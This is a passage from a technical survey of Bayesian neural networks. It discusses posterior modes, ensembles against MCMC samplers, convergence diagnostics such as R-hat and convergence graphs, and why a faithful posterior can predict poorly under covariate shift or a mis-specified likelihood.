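The entropy split gives this test an exact form. If $m$ is the mode that contains the weights $w$, the epistemic part divides in two:

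$$I(y; w \mid x, D) = \underbrace{I(y; m \mid x, D)}_{\text{between modes}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid m, x, D)}_{\text{within modes}}.$$

The within-mode term is the average disagreement among networks in the same mode, which local sampling can estimate. The between-mode term is zero if every mode gives the same averaged prediction. For the photograph of the cat, the between-mode term accounted for all 0.71 bits, because the networks within each mode agreed. Copies add nothing to the between-mode term, so comparing predictions rather than weights removes them automatically. A mode with little weight can't add much. Separating one that holds 1% of the posterior from the rest adds at most 0.08 bits, however unusual its predictions are.

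### Separate training runs against samples around one run

Nobody can compute either term exactly for a large network, so researchers compare trained networks instead. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied why ensembles predicted better than the approximate Bayesian methods of the time in *Deep Ensembles*. They hypothesized that separate training runs reach different functions, while those methods only vary the weights around one solution. They used "mode" to mean a distinct function, not a region that traps a chain.

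"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" (Fort et al., 2019) compares image classifiers trained from different random starts with samples drawn around a single trained network. It measures disagreement, the fraction of test images to which two networks give different labels. Less accurate networks disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, so the paper divides this fraction by the error rate. The samples came from moving the trained network's weights in random directions, switching off random units (dropout), and drawing from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to weights from the last part of training. At a given accuracy, these samples disagreed less with the original network than separately trained networks did. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

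They also showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. For $M$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, they define the divergence as

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Dividing this sum by $M$ gives the epistemic part of the entropy. With five networks per method, the divergence was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for points along a single run. Around one solution, it was 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for a Gaussian that allowed for correlations between weights, and 0.034 for one that did not.

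This is good evidence that separate runs find functions that simple local methods miss. But none of those methods samples the posterior, so the true spread within a mode could be wider. In an appendix, Fort and colleagues came closer to a proper comparison by running the cyclical sampler of Zhang and colleagues from three random starts, with three 50-epoch cycles each. Separately trained networks still differed more than networks from different cycles of the same run, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

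A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still explains the success of ensembles in this way and describes the modes as separated by high-loss barriers. But Fort and colleagues themselves confirmed Garipov and colleagues' finding that a curved path can avoid the barriers and that predictions change along it. Two networks can therefore make different predictions without lying in separate regions.

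### Two solutions in a network with nine parameters

In a very small network, a sampler can explore nearly the whole posterior and measure the weight of each mode. One suitable method is nested sampling, which starts with $n$ points from the prior. At each step it removes the point with the lowest likelihood and draws a replacement from the prior, accepting only settings with a higher likelihood than the removed point. The remaining region shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-1/n}$ each time, so after $i$ steps it holds a fraction $X_i \approx e^{-i/n}$ of the prior. If $L_i$ is the likelihood of the $i$-th point removed, the normalizing constant is

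$$Z \approx \sum_i L_i\,(X_{i-1} - X_i).$$

Each term, divided by $Z$, is the posterior weight of the point removed at that step. When the points split into clusters, the algorithm can estimate a separate constant, the local evidence, for each cluster. A cluster's share of the total evidence is its mode weight. Nested sampling can still miss a mode if no point is inside it when the clusters separate. With 1,000 points, this happens 37% of the time for a mode that occupies a thousandth of the remaining region.

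*Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) applied the method with 1,000 points to a network with two inputs, two hidden units and nine parameters. The 220 training points were scattered around the four corners of a square, in groups of 30, 100, 10 and 80. The network had to distinguish one diagonal pair of corners from the other, and there was enough noise for the two classes to overlap. Every parameter had a uniform prior between $-5$ and $5$.

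The sampler found 14 modes whose local evidence was at least a thousandth of the largest. Yallup and colleagues then restricted the prior to exclude equivalent copies, which left two modes and didn't appear to change the averaged predictions. But the restriction can also exclude every copy of a solution. For example, the hidden units might have incoming weights (3, 1) and (2, 1) in one network, and (3, 2) and (1, 1) in another. These networks compute different functions, yet the restriction excludes one of them along with all its copies. Since the averaged predictions looked the same, the restriction probably didn't remove an important solution, but two is not a rigorous count of the distinct modes.

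The two modes made different predictions, and both had enough weight to affect the average. One contained the best fit to the training data but did worse on new data than the weighted mixture. The other fitted the training data less well but, on average, did better on new data than the mixture. A method that kept only the best-fitting mode would have missed the mode that generalized better. The mixture also produced a boundary between the classes that no single network of this size can represent.

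This is the clearest evidence that genuinely different modes exist, but it comes from one tiny problem. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (Javid, Handley and colleagues, 2020) used nested sampling on networks with up to 156 parameters, and Yallup and colleagues put the method's usual limit at around 1,000. They expect larger networks to have more competing solutions, but Wiese and colleagues attribute extra modes to limited capacity, which suggests larger networks would have fewer.

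### A thousand trained networks

If a large network had only a few distinct solutions, many separate training runs would produce near-duplicates. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, looked for near-duplicates among 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. They measured disagreement between pairs of networks with the same mutual information used in the entropy split. Disagreement varied very little from pair to pair, so near-duplicates were extremely rare. But in a network with only 392 parameters, some pairs disagreed less than half as much as expected.

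A thousand networks form about 500,000 pairs. If there were a hundred equally likely solutions, about 5,000 of those pairs would share one. The result is therefore strong evidence against there being only a handful of modes, each containing networks that make nearly identical predictions. It is equally consistent with an enormous number of distinct modes and with a few broad regions in which networks disagree almost as much as networks from different regions do.

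Laurent and colleagues also compared local methods around one network with the same methods around ten. The table gives the mutual information on CIFAR-100 images and then on images of house numbers, which the networks were not trained on. Laplace's method fits a Gaussian using the curvature at the solution, and SWAG fits one to weights collected during further training. The variational method learns a separate Gaussian for each weight.

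| Method | Around one network | Around ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.060 / 0.096 | 0.238 / 0.770 |
| Variational method | 0.008 / 0.022 | 0.445 / 1.104 |
| SWAG | 0.027 / 0.147 | 0.075 / 0.330 |
| Laplace's method | 0.313 / 0.706 | 0.505 / 1.283 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 0.000 / 0.001 | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | not applicable | 0.265 / 0.901 |

Using ten networks instead of one increased the disagreement between predictions for every method tested with both, which supports the view that separate runs add new functions. But the spread around one network depended heavily on the method. Laplace's method, applied only to the last layer, gave over three quarters as much disagreement as the deep ensemble on house numbers. The stochastic-gradient HMC samples made almost identical predictions, so that chain probably explored very little of its own mode, and comparing separate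 runs with such a poor local sampler exaggerates their advantage.

Another problem is that Laurent and colleagues use the collection of trained networks as their estimate of the posterior. The collection shows that many different functions fit the data, but not how much weight each should have.

Disagreement on familiar images also poorly predicted disagreement on unfamiliar ones. Across pairs of networks, the two had no significant correlation when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. The correlation was only 0.06 when the familiar images came from TinyImageNet and the unfamiliar ones were pictures of textures. Agreement between chains on test images may therefore be weak evidence that they agree on very different inputs.

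### Equal scores and different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such predictors can behave differently on other kinds of data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in random seed. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images, and a network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

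Pairs of these networks gave different labels to 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of images from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. They disagreed more on ObjectNet mainly because they made more mistakes, with an error rate of 74.1% compared with 24.1% on ImageNet. Dividing disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues do, gives similar values of 0.66 for ImageNet and 0.69 for ObjectNet. The pixelated images are better evidence of systematic differences, because some networks were much more accurate than others on them.

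D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with medical images. They trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training, and compared the calibration curves of two of them. These curves plot predicted probabilities against actual frequencies. They were nearly identical on images from four types of camera used in training, but clearly different on images from a fifth type.

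McAfee and Barnes trained 100 networks to forecast El Niño from simulated data for 1850 to 1949, then tested them on simulations that ran to 2098. The networks' disagreement and errors both grew as warming shifted the inputs away from the training data. The average entropy of the individual networks was a less reliable warning than their disagreement.

None of these experiments tested whether the networks were in separate modes. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 larger classifiers from a single pretrained network. Pairs of these still disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet images, even though many of them plausibly stayed in the same region because they shared a starting point.

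### How one region can contain many functions and still miss some

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, show that different predictions need not come from copies or from differences in fit. They study regression networks whose inner weights can take only a finite list of settings, $\Theta_1, \dots, \Theta_J$, while the last layer has a Gaussian prior. Once the inner weights are fixed, the last layer is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression, so the prediction is an exact mixture:

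$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} p(\Theta_j \mid D)\; N\big(y;\, \mu_j(x),\, s_j^2(x)\big).$$

Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 inner settings that fit the training data equally well and were not relabelled or rescaled copies of one another. For some new inputs, these settings predicted clearly different values, which gave the mixture several peaks. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that settings outside these 1,000 could fill the gaps between the peaks. They leave open whether their solutions lie in one basin once copies are accounted for. If they do, that basin contains a wide range of functions.

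Trained networks provide more direct evidence of such variety. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of networks, with each group branching from one partly trained network. The networks branched late enough that averaging their final weights gave a better network than the individual ones, a sign that they lie in one connected region. Yet they shared only a fraction of their correct predictions, and networks from different regions shared even fewer.

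In a version of the cat example that matches this pattern, three quarters of the networks in the first mode give the photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a cat and the rest give it 0.05, while the second mode has the opposite proportions. The total epistemic uncertainty is still 0.71 bits, but 0.56 bits lie within the modes and only 0.15 between them. A chain that explores the first mode thoroughly samples networks of both kinds and captures most of the uncertainty. However, it still gives an average probability of 0.73 instead of the 0.5 that both modes give together.

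Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC chains mixed well in their predictions, even though separate training runs are diverse. Both can be true because the chains could sample many different functions within a connected region, and agree on most test predictions, without covering every function in the posterior. The chains agreed less often on corrupted images, where missing functions would be more likely to matter.

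Whether two regions count as connected also depends on how large the region of well-performing networks between them is. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) fitted a Gaussian to each weight of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, starting from different seeds. They then interpolated linearly between the means and standard deviations of the fitted distributions. Along this path, the network with each weight set to its mean performed much better at 16 or 32 times the usual width than in narrow networks, but predictions averaged over sampled networks were still very poor.

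The barrier arose because the signal inside the network was weaker at the midpoint of the path than at its ends. A typical hidden layer's squared output, relative to its input, was about a quarter as large at the midpoint, so the same noise in the weights was about four times as strong relative to the signal. Halving the noise's standard deviations at the midpoint, and reducing them less elsewhere along the path, removed most of the barrier.

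These Gaussians only roughly approximate the posterior, and a real chain could take a curved route. But the result fits the narrowing that Di Carlo and colleagues described, in which a low-loss path is too narrow for a sampler to follow.

If a longer chain can move between two regions by a wider route, they count as one mode. The total epistemic uncertainty stays the same, but the disagreement between the regions moves from the between-mode term to the within-mode term. Chains from very long HMC runs can therefore differ little on a network where short runs would need several starting points to cover the same regions.

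## How to tell whether the modes have been found

Comparisons between modes use only networks that some chain or training run has already reached. No diagnostic can rule out further modes, because a sampler learns about the posterior only at the points where it evaluates the density. Suppose the chains appear to mix perfectly on a posterior $\pi$, and replace it with

$$\pi'(w) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi(w) + \varepsilon\,\nu(w),$$

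where $\nu$ lies entirely in a region that the chains never examine. Everywhere else, the density has only shrunk by the constant factor $1 - \varepsilon$, which samplers ignore. With the same random numbers, every chain takes exactly the same steps and every diagnostic has the same value, whether $\varepsilon$ is 0 or 0.99.

Running independent chains can still put an upper bound on how likely a chain is to reach a mode that they all missed. If each chain has a one in twenty chance of reaching a mode, the probability that sixty chains all miss it is less than 5%. But a mode that only one chain in a million reaches could hold most of the posterior mass.

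### Sorting chains into groups

A high R-hat shows that chains disagree but not how. The MCMC convergence graph, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2026, sorts the chains into groups:

1. Compute R-hat separately for every pair of chains. Eight chains give 28 values.
2. Link two chains if their R-hat is below a threshold, by default 1.05.
3. Count the groups of two or more linked chains, and the isolated chains that have no links.

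The graph separates three patterns:

- **One group and no isolated chains.** All the chains explored the same part of the posterior. They may have covered all of it, or they may all have missed the same modes.
- **Several groups and no isolated chains.** The chains are stuck in different modes, and at least two chains found each of these modes.
- **Some isolated chains.** An isolated chain may be the only one to have found its mode, or it may have failed to mix.

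Eight chains sampling a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians had an overall R-hat of 5.7. The graph split them into groups of five and three, which matched the true modes but not their equal weights. Gu and colleagues warn that group sizes should never be used to estimate mode weights.

A model of how a drug spreads through the body resembles a neural network more closely, because swapping two pairs of its rate constants leaves the predicted concentrations unchanged, much like swapping two hidden units. The chains again split into groups of three and five on those four rate constants but agreed on the other four parameters.

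### How many chains the graph needs

Suppose there are $M$ modes and each of $n$ chains is equally likely to land in any of them. A chain is isolated if the other $n - 1$ chains all miss its mode, so the expected number of isolated chains is

$$\mathbb{E}[I] = n\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{n-1}.$$

By the same reasoning, the expected number of modes that no chain finds is $M(1 - 1/M)^n$. The table gives both figures for ten modes.

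| Chains | Isolated chains | Modes missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Finding each of ten modes twice takes at least twenty chains, but twenty chains are very unlikely to spread that evenly by chance. In a test by Gu and colleagues with three modes, the graph gave the right count in all ten repeats only with 23 or more chains.

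Running more chains also produces more false alarms. If each chain has a 2% chance of disagreeing with all the others because it sampled badly, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 chains will do so. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with different numbers of chains and checking that the number of groups stops changing.

The share of chains that are alone in their mode also estimates the chance that another chain would find a new mode. With 20 chains and ten modes that are equally easy to find, this share averages 13.5%, and the chance that a 21st chain would land in an undiscovered mode is 12.2%. The two figures stay close even when some modes are easier to find than others. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate and use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. It does not measure how much of the posterior the undiscovered modes hold.

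### Raw weights or predictions

The graph cannot work on the raw weights of a neural network. One layer of 50 tanh units produces $3 \times 10^{79}$ equivalent copies, so the chance that any two of 1,000 chains get stuck near the same copy is about $2 \times 10^{-74}$. All 1,000 chains would be isolated even if they sampled the same functions perfectly, and the graph would look the same as it does when every chain fails to mix.

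Averaging R-hat over all the weights can cause the opposite error, making the whole network appear to have converged while the chains still occupy separate clusters in the first layer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer and colleagues found that weights in the deeper layers vary more within each chain, which lowers their R-hat and therefore the average.

Predictions are a more promising basis for the graph, because $M$ is then the number of modes that predict differently. In Wiese and colleagues' example, 57%, 35% and 8% of chains end up in three such modes, so on average only 0.3 of 20 chains would be isolated. With 10,000 equally likely modes, however, an average of 49.8 out of 50 chains would be isolated. Laurent and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates among 1,000 trained image classifiers, so a large network could well have too many modes for the graph to be useful. But chains may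 overlap more than single trained networks do, because they sample a region around each solution.

The graph also needs a rule for combining many predictions. A strict rule links two chains only if they agree on every quantity. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ten classes, which gives 100,000 predicted probabilities. In Izmailov and colleagues' long HMC runs, about 9% of these had an R-hat of 1.1 or more, so the strict rule would probably isolate all three chains despite their broad agreement. Linking chains that agree on 95% of predictions would be more practical, though that threshold would be arbitrary. Gu and colleagues' largest example has eight parameters, so it is unclear how well any such rule would work for a neural network.

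### The dispute over function-space diagnostics

Izmailov and colleagues compute R-hat on predictions so that modes with different weights but the same predictions don't count as different. Sommer and colleagues object that R-hat counts disagreement between chains as a failure. They argue that chains in different modes should differ, as the chains did in their own well-calibrated regression networks. Sommer and Rügamer later wrote that function-space metrics can promote "misleading homogeneity".

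This objection is convincing for pooled chains but not for a single chain. If one chain has to represent the whole posterior, disagreement with another chain proves that at least one of them has failed. If the user intends to pool the chains, some disagreement is expected, and discarding the chains that differ would reduce coverage.

Function-space R-hat can also make chains look alike when they differ, depending on which function it uses. For the same chains, Sommer and colleagues found values fairly close to 1.1 for the root mean squared error, but often considerably higher values for the test likelihood. The squared error doesn't directly measure how confident each prediction is. Similarly, R-hat for accuracy is close to 1 if one chain misclassifies 10% of the images and another misclassifies a different 10%.

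Random noise can also hide disagreement between chains. R-hat can be computed on random outcomes, one drawn from each sampled network. Suppose one chain predicts 0 on average and another predicts 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1. R-hat is 3.7 for the predicted values but only 1.06 for the random outcomes. Comparing predicted values or probabilities at each input is therefore safer.

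Sommer and colleagues propose comparing each chain with itself instead. They cut the chain into four pieces and compute R-hat across them for each layer. The values were close to or below 1.1 for models that predicted well. This check can reveal a chain that is still drifting, but a chain stuck in one mode easily passes it.

A healthy acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that a sampler has found the modes either. When the no-U-turn sampler started from a bad point, it rejected almost every proposal at first, then shrank its steps until it accepted them. The chain kept moving in tiny steps around its starting point.

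### Flat runs that had not converged

A run can look stable for millions of steps and still be far from finished. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) sampled fully connected ReLU networks that distinguished cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They used 2.5 training images for every unit in a layer, such as 500 images for layers of 200 units, and assumed label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With up to five hidden layers, the chains settled normally. With six or more, the training and test losses levelled off for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

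The length of the plateau depended on the sampler. In an eight-layer network, the no-U-turn sampler left the plateau after a few hundred iterations. In a six-layer network, the plateau lasted for millions of steps with Langevin dynamics, its Metropolis-corrected version and a gradient-free method. All the prediction statistics seemed to have converged during that time.

The drop was sharper in larger networks with the same ratio of images to units, so it isn't specific to small networks. The four samplers also agreed on the losses after the drop, so a fault in any one of them is unlikely to explain it.

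The losses on the plateau also matched an approximate formula that Baglioni and colleagues had derived for such networks, and they continued the trend from shallower networks. The losses after the drop did not. Someone who stopped before the drop would have had a flat run that agreed with the theory but gave the wrong answer. R-hat might not have revealed the error, because chains that are all on the same plateau agree with one another.

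Baglioni and colleagues don't know what causes the drop. They never saw a chain return to the plateau, which suggests that the plateau holds little of the posterior. But the lower level could be another, longer plateau. They report the drops only for this image task with ReLU units. In other experiments, independent chains gave consistent predictions for individual test inputs, even in networks with around a million weights. Long plateaus may therefore be uncommon, but a chain that stays flat could still be on one.

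### When to stop adding chains

A practical rule is to add chains until the pooled samples' log predictive density on held-out data levels off. Sommer and colleagues point out that this score levelled off early in Wiese and colleagues' experiments with more than 1,200 chains. The rule directly measures whether more chains improve predictions on data like the held-out set.

It is a poor test of coverage, though, because each new chain has less influence on a larger pool. Suppose 20 equally weighted chains give an observation a density of $q$, and a new chain gives it a density of $r$. The score for that observation changes by

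$$\log\left(1 + \frac{r/q - 1}{21}\right).$$

If the new chain assigns twice the pool's density to 1% of the held-out observations and matches the pool on the rest, the average score rises by only 0.0005. Most experiments would miss so small a rise, yet the chain may have found a mode that matters greatly for unusual inputs.

Liang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits shows the same problem. Increasing the anchored HMC chains from 10 to 80 barely changed the negative log-likelihood but raised the epistemic entropy on unfamiliar inputs by about 16%, so the extra chains were still adding disagreement after the score had levelled off. If unfamiliar inputs matter, it is worth tracking disagreement on them as well as the held-out score.

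Sommer and colleagues also give a rule for ending a single chain. Let $\ell_t$ be the held-out log predictive density of the chain's first $t$ samples, averaged together. Sampling stops when this value is close to its average over the previous $m$ steps:

$$\left| \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=t-m}^{t-1} \ell_s - \ell_t \right| < \epsilon.$$

One rule is to stop a chain when the score of its running average levels off, and use the computation saved to start a new chain. In experiments with this rule, most chains levelled off after a few samples, often at different scores. However, the $t$-th sample changes the running average by only about $1/t$ of its difference from that average, so the curve tends to flatten whether or not the chain has finished exploring. In the deep networks that Baglioni and colleagues studied, this rule would probably have stopped many chains on the plateau.

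### Problems with known answers

Researchers can also test a sampler on a problem with a known posterior. Such a test can reveal wrong mode weights as well as missed modes, as the two-component mixture described earlier did. For networks with very few parameters, nested sampling can supply reference weights. Deep linear networks provide exact answers at up to 100 million parameters, but only for sampling around one solution.

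The symmetry of hidden units provides a partial test for networks of any size. If every unit in a layer has the same prior, the incoming weights of units 1 and 2 must have the same posterior distribution. A chain that moves freely between copies of a mode that differ only in the order of the units will reproduce this equality, while a chain stuck near one copy generally will not. The test has to use one chain at a time, because a pool of chains with random starts can look symmetric even if no chain ever moves between copies.

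Failing this test counts against any claim that the sampler crosses between modes. Passing it is weaker evidence that it does, because a sampler that crosses between identical copies of a mode can still fail to cross between modes of different widths.

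## Whether wider coverage improves predictions and uncertainty estimates

A sampler can cover the posterior well and still predict worse than a simpler method. Matching the posterior, predicting well and flagging unfamiliar inputs are separate goals. If the prior and likelihood are right, averaging predictions over the exact posterior gives the best expected log predictive density, so better coverage should improve predictions. That guarantee doesn't hold if either one is wrong, or if the new inputs come from a different source than the training data.

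### A reference comparison on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues used their long HMC runs as a stand-in for the true posterior and measured how closely other methods matched them. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation compares the full predictions. For $n$ images, with $\hat p$ for HMC's probabilities and $p$ for the other method's, it is

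$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac12 \sum_{c} \left|\hat p(c \mid x_i) - p(c \mid x_i)\right|.$$

A value of 0 means identical predictions. All the methods in the table used the same 20-layer residual network. The last two columns average over 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
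|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Variational method | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |

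On ordinary images, the methods closest to HMC were also the most accurate. The deep ensemble matched HMC better than the variational method did, even though only the variational method is explicitly designed to approximate the posterior. But the deep ensemble and the variational method were the best calibrated, while HMC was less confident than its accuracy justified.

On corrupted images, HMC was 6 percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble and about as accurate as a single trained network. Closeness to HMC did not determine accuracy on these images, since the single network was furthest from HMC, while SGLD, the most accurate method, was fairly close to it.

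Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could reveal unfamiliar images. They measured how often a CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than an image from another dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the other dataset, the rate was 85.7% for HMC and 85.3% for the deep ensemble. With images of house numbers, it was 88.1% for HMC and 85.3% for the ensemble. A specialised detector, which measures how far the network's features for an image lie from those of the training classes, reached 88.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.1% on house numbers. For someone who only wants to flag unfamiliar images, a specialised detector may therefore be more useful than better coverage of the posterior.

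HMC was better than the ensemble at spotting house numbers but much worse at classifying corrupted images. Both results could occur because the sampled networks react erratically to unfamiliar inputs. This would make them disagree more, which would lower their average confidence but also make mistakes more likely.

### Why a faithful posterior fails on corrupted images

In a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the erratic behaviour to weights that the training data leave undetermined. Covariate shift means the inputs change between training and use while the correct answer for each input stays the same. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single trained network.

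As noted earlier, the training data leave a weight $w_k$ undetermined if it multiplies a pixel that is black, with value zero, in every training image. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the remaining weights $v$, then

$$p(w_k, v \mid D) \propto p(D \mid v)\, p(v)\, p(w_k),$$

so the posterior of $w_k$ is just its prior. A correct sampler draws this weight at random. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes it to zero, where a Gaussian prior has its peak.

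The difference appears when the pixel lights up. Suppose an image has 100 such pixels, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and fog raises all the pixels to 1. The input to a hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, whereas in the trained network it doesn't change.

Averaging many networks doesn't remove the problem, as it would in a linear model, where the random changes would cancel in the average prediction. A ReLU unit with an input of $-1$ in the trained network outputs zero there, but its average output across the sampled networks is 0.083. Every unit in the layer shifts in a similar way, so the next layer receives inputs unlike those in training.

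If every training input satisfies a linear relation $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$, one combination of each first-layer unit's weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. Pixels that are black in every training image are a special case. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to handwritten digits. When the noise followed the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, HMC's accuracy fell sharply while the trained network remained robust. When it followed the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two did about equally well. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the outcome depended on the direction of the noise.

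A deep ensemble avoids the problem because each member is a trained network with the undetermined weights near zero. These weights can vary freely within a single mode, so a long chain that never left its starting mode would fail in the same way. The failure therefore doesn't come from covering too many modes. A short chain that starts from a trained network may do better because the undetermined weights haven't had time to spread out.

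The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a different prior for the first layer:

$$p(w) = N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Weights can then vary widely only in directions where the inputs vary. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although it still did worse than one trained network on images with altered contrast. It gave little improvement for a convolutional network on handwritten digits until they added a second, more specialised change to the prior. The improvement suggests that much of HMC's poor showing came from accurately sampling a posterior with an unsuitable prior.

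### When colder posteriors predict better

The likelihood can also be unsuitable, which may explain why researchers often get better predictions from a cold posterior, one with a temperature $T$ below 1. Setting $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single trained network, and that lowering $T$ helped. This cold posterior effect seems to undermine the case for better coverage, because lowering $T$ concentrates probability around the peaks.

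Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with the layers they used for their own network. Cooling from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.1$ raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without augmentation. Their HMC runs on film reviews also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$, out of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10.

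Augmented copies give the network extra information, but the usual likelihood still counts each image once, so it gives the data too little weight. Cooling compensates for this, and *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) shows that cooling the likelihood but not the prior is enough.

However, augmentation can't be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models with a proper likelihood for augmented data, and the effect persisted. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci (2021) showed that augmentation, artificial curation of the data and bad priors can each produce the effect on their own, and doubts that there is a simple fix.

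Curation matters because benchmark datasets tend to contain images with clear labels. Suppose a dataset includes an image as a cat only if three people independently label it "cat". If a network gives that label a probability of $p$, the probability of three "cat" labels is $p^3$, but the usual likelihood uses $p$. The likelihood therefore assumes more label noise than the data contain. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), modelling this noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

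*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. Marek and colleagues likewise conclude that the proposed explanations for why cooling helps all seem to involve either underfitting or overestimating the noise in the training labels.

The approximation itself can also make the predictions too spread out. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested several approximate methods with four families of prior on three image datasets, varying the temperature from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The results depended heavily on the method and little on the prior. Methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while Laplace's method gave mixed results.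 Augmentation cannot explain these differences because the training didn't use it. However, Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, so they don't rule out a larger role for the prior.

Cooling may also reduce the problems caused by undetermined weights. Cooling the whole posterior shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, so at $T = 10^{-3}$ they vary only about 3% as much as under the prior. Cooling only the likelihood would leave their spread unchanged. At $T = 10^{-3}$, HMC became about as robust to random noise on handwritten digits as a trained network. But cooling doesn't help with every kind of covariate shift. In the follow-up experiments, a temperature of $10^{-2}$ helped with some kinds of noise, made results worse on brightened and striped digits, and gave no significant improvement on average.

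If the likelihood is too weak, the exact posterior includes many networks that fit the data poorly, and a sampler with full coverage averages over them in proportion to their posterior probability. A method that stays close to trained networks leaves them out and may predict better. In the earlier example with two Cauchy distributions, a wrong likelihood instead put almost all the probability on one of two useful peaks. A sampler can therefore predict poorly even when it covers the whole posterior.

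### More modes or more samples from each

Even with a suitable model, a limited budget forces a choice between visiting more modes and exploring each one more thoroughly. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, tested both on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures. They built ensembles of 1 to 16 networks, then explored around each network in one of three ways:

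- saving the weights after each of the last ten epochs of training, at a small constant learning rate;
- fitting a Gaussian to each weight of the output layer;
- running HMC on the output layer.

They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, which for one image is the sum over classes of $(y_c - p_c)^2$. Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and lower scores are better. Adding networks improved the score for every architecture and method. Exploring around each network improved it little or not at all. Saving ten sets of weights gave almost the same score as saving only the last one.

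More recent results favour sampling within modes. In the pSMILE experiments that Sommer and Rügamer cite, sampling around each ResNet-18 network improved the log predictive density on CIFAR-10. These experiments used a different sampler, budget and metric from the 2021 study.

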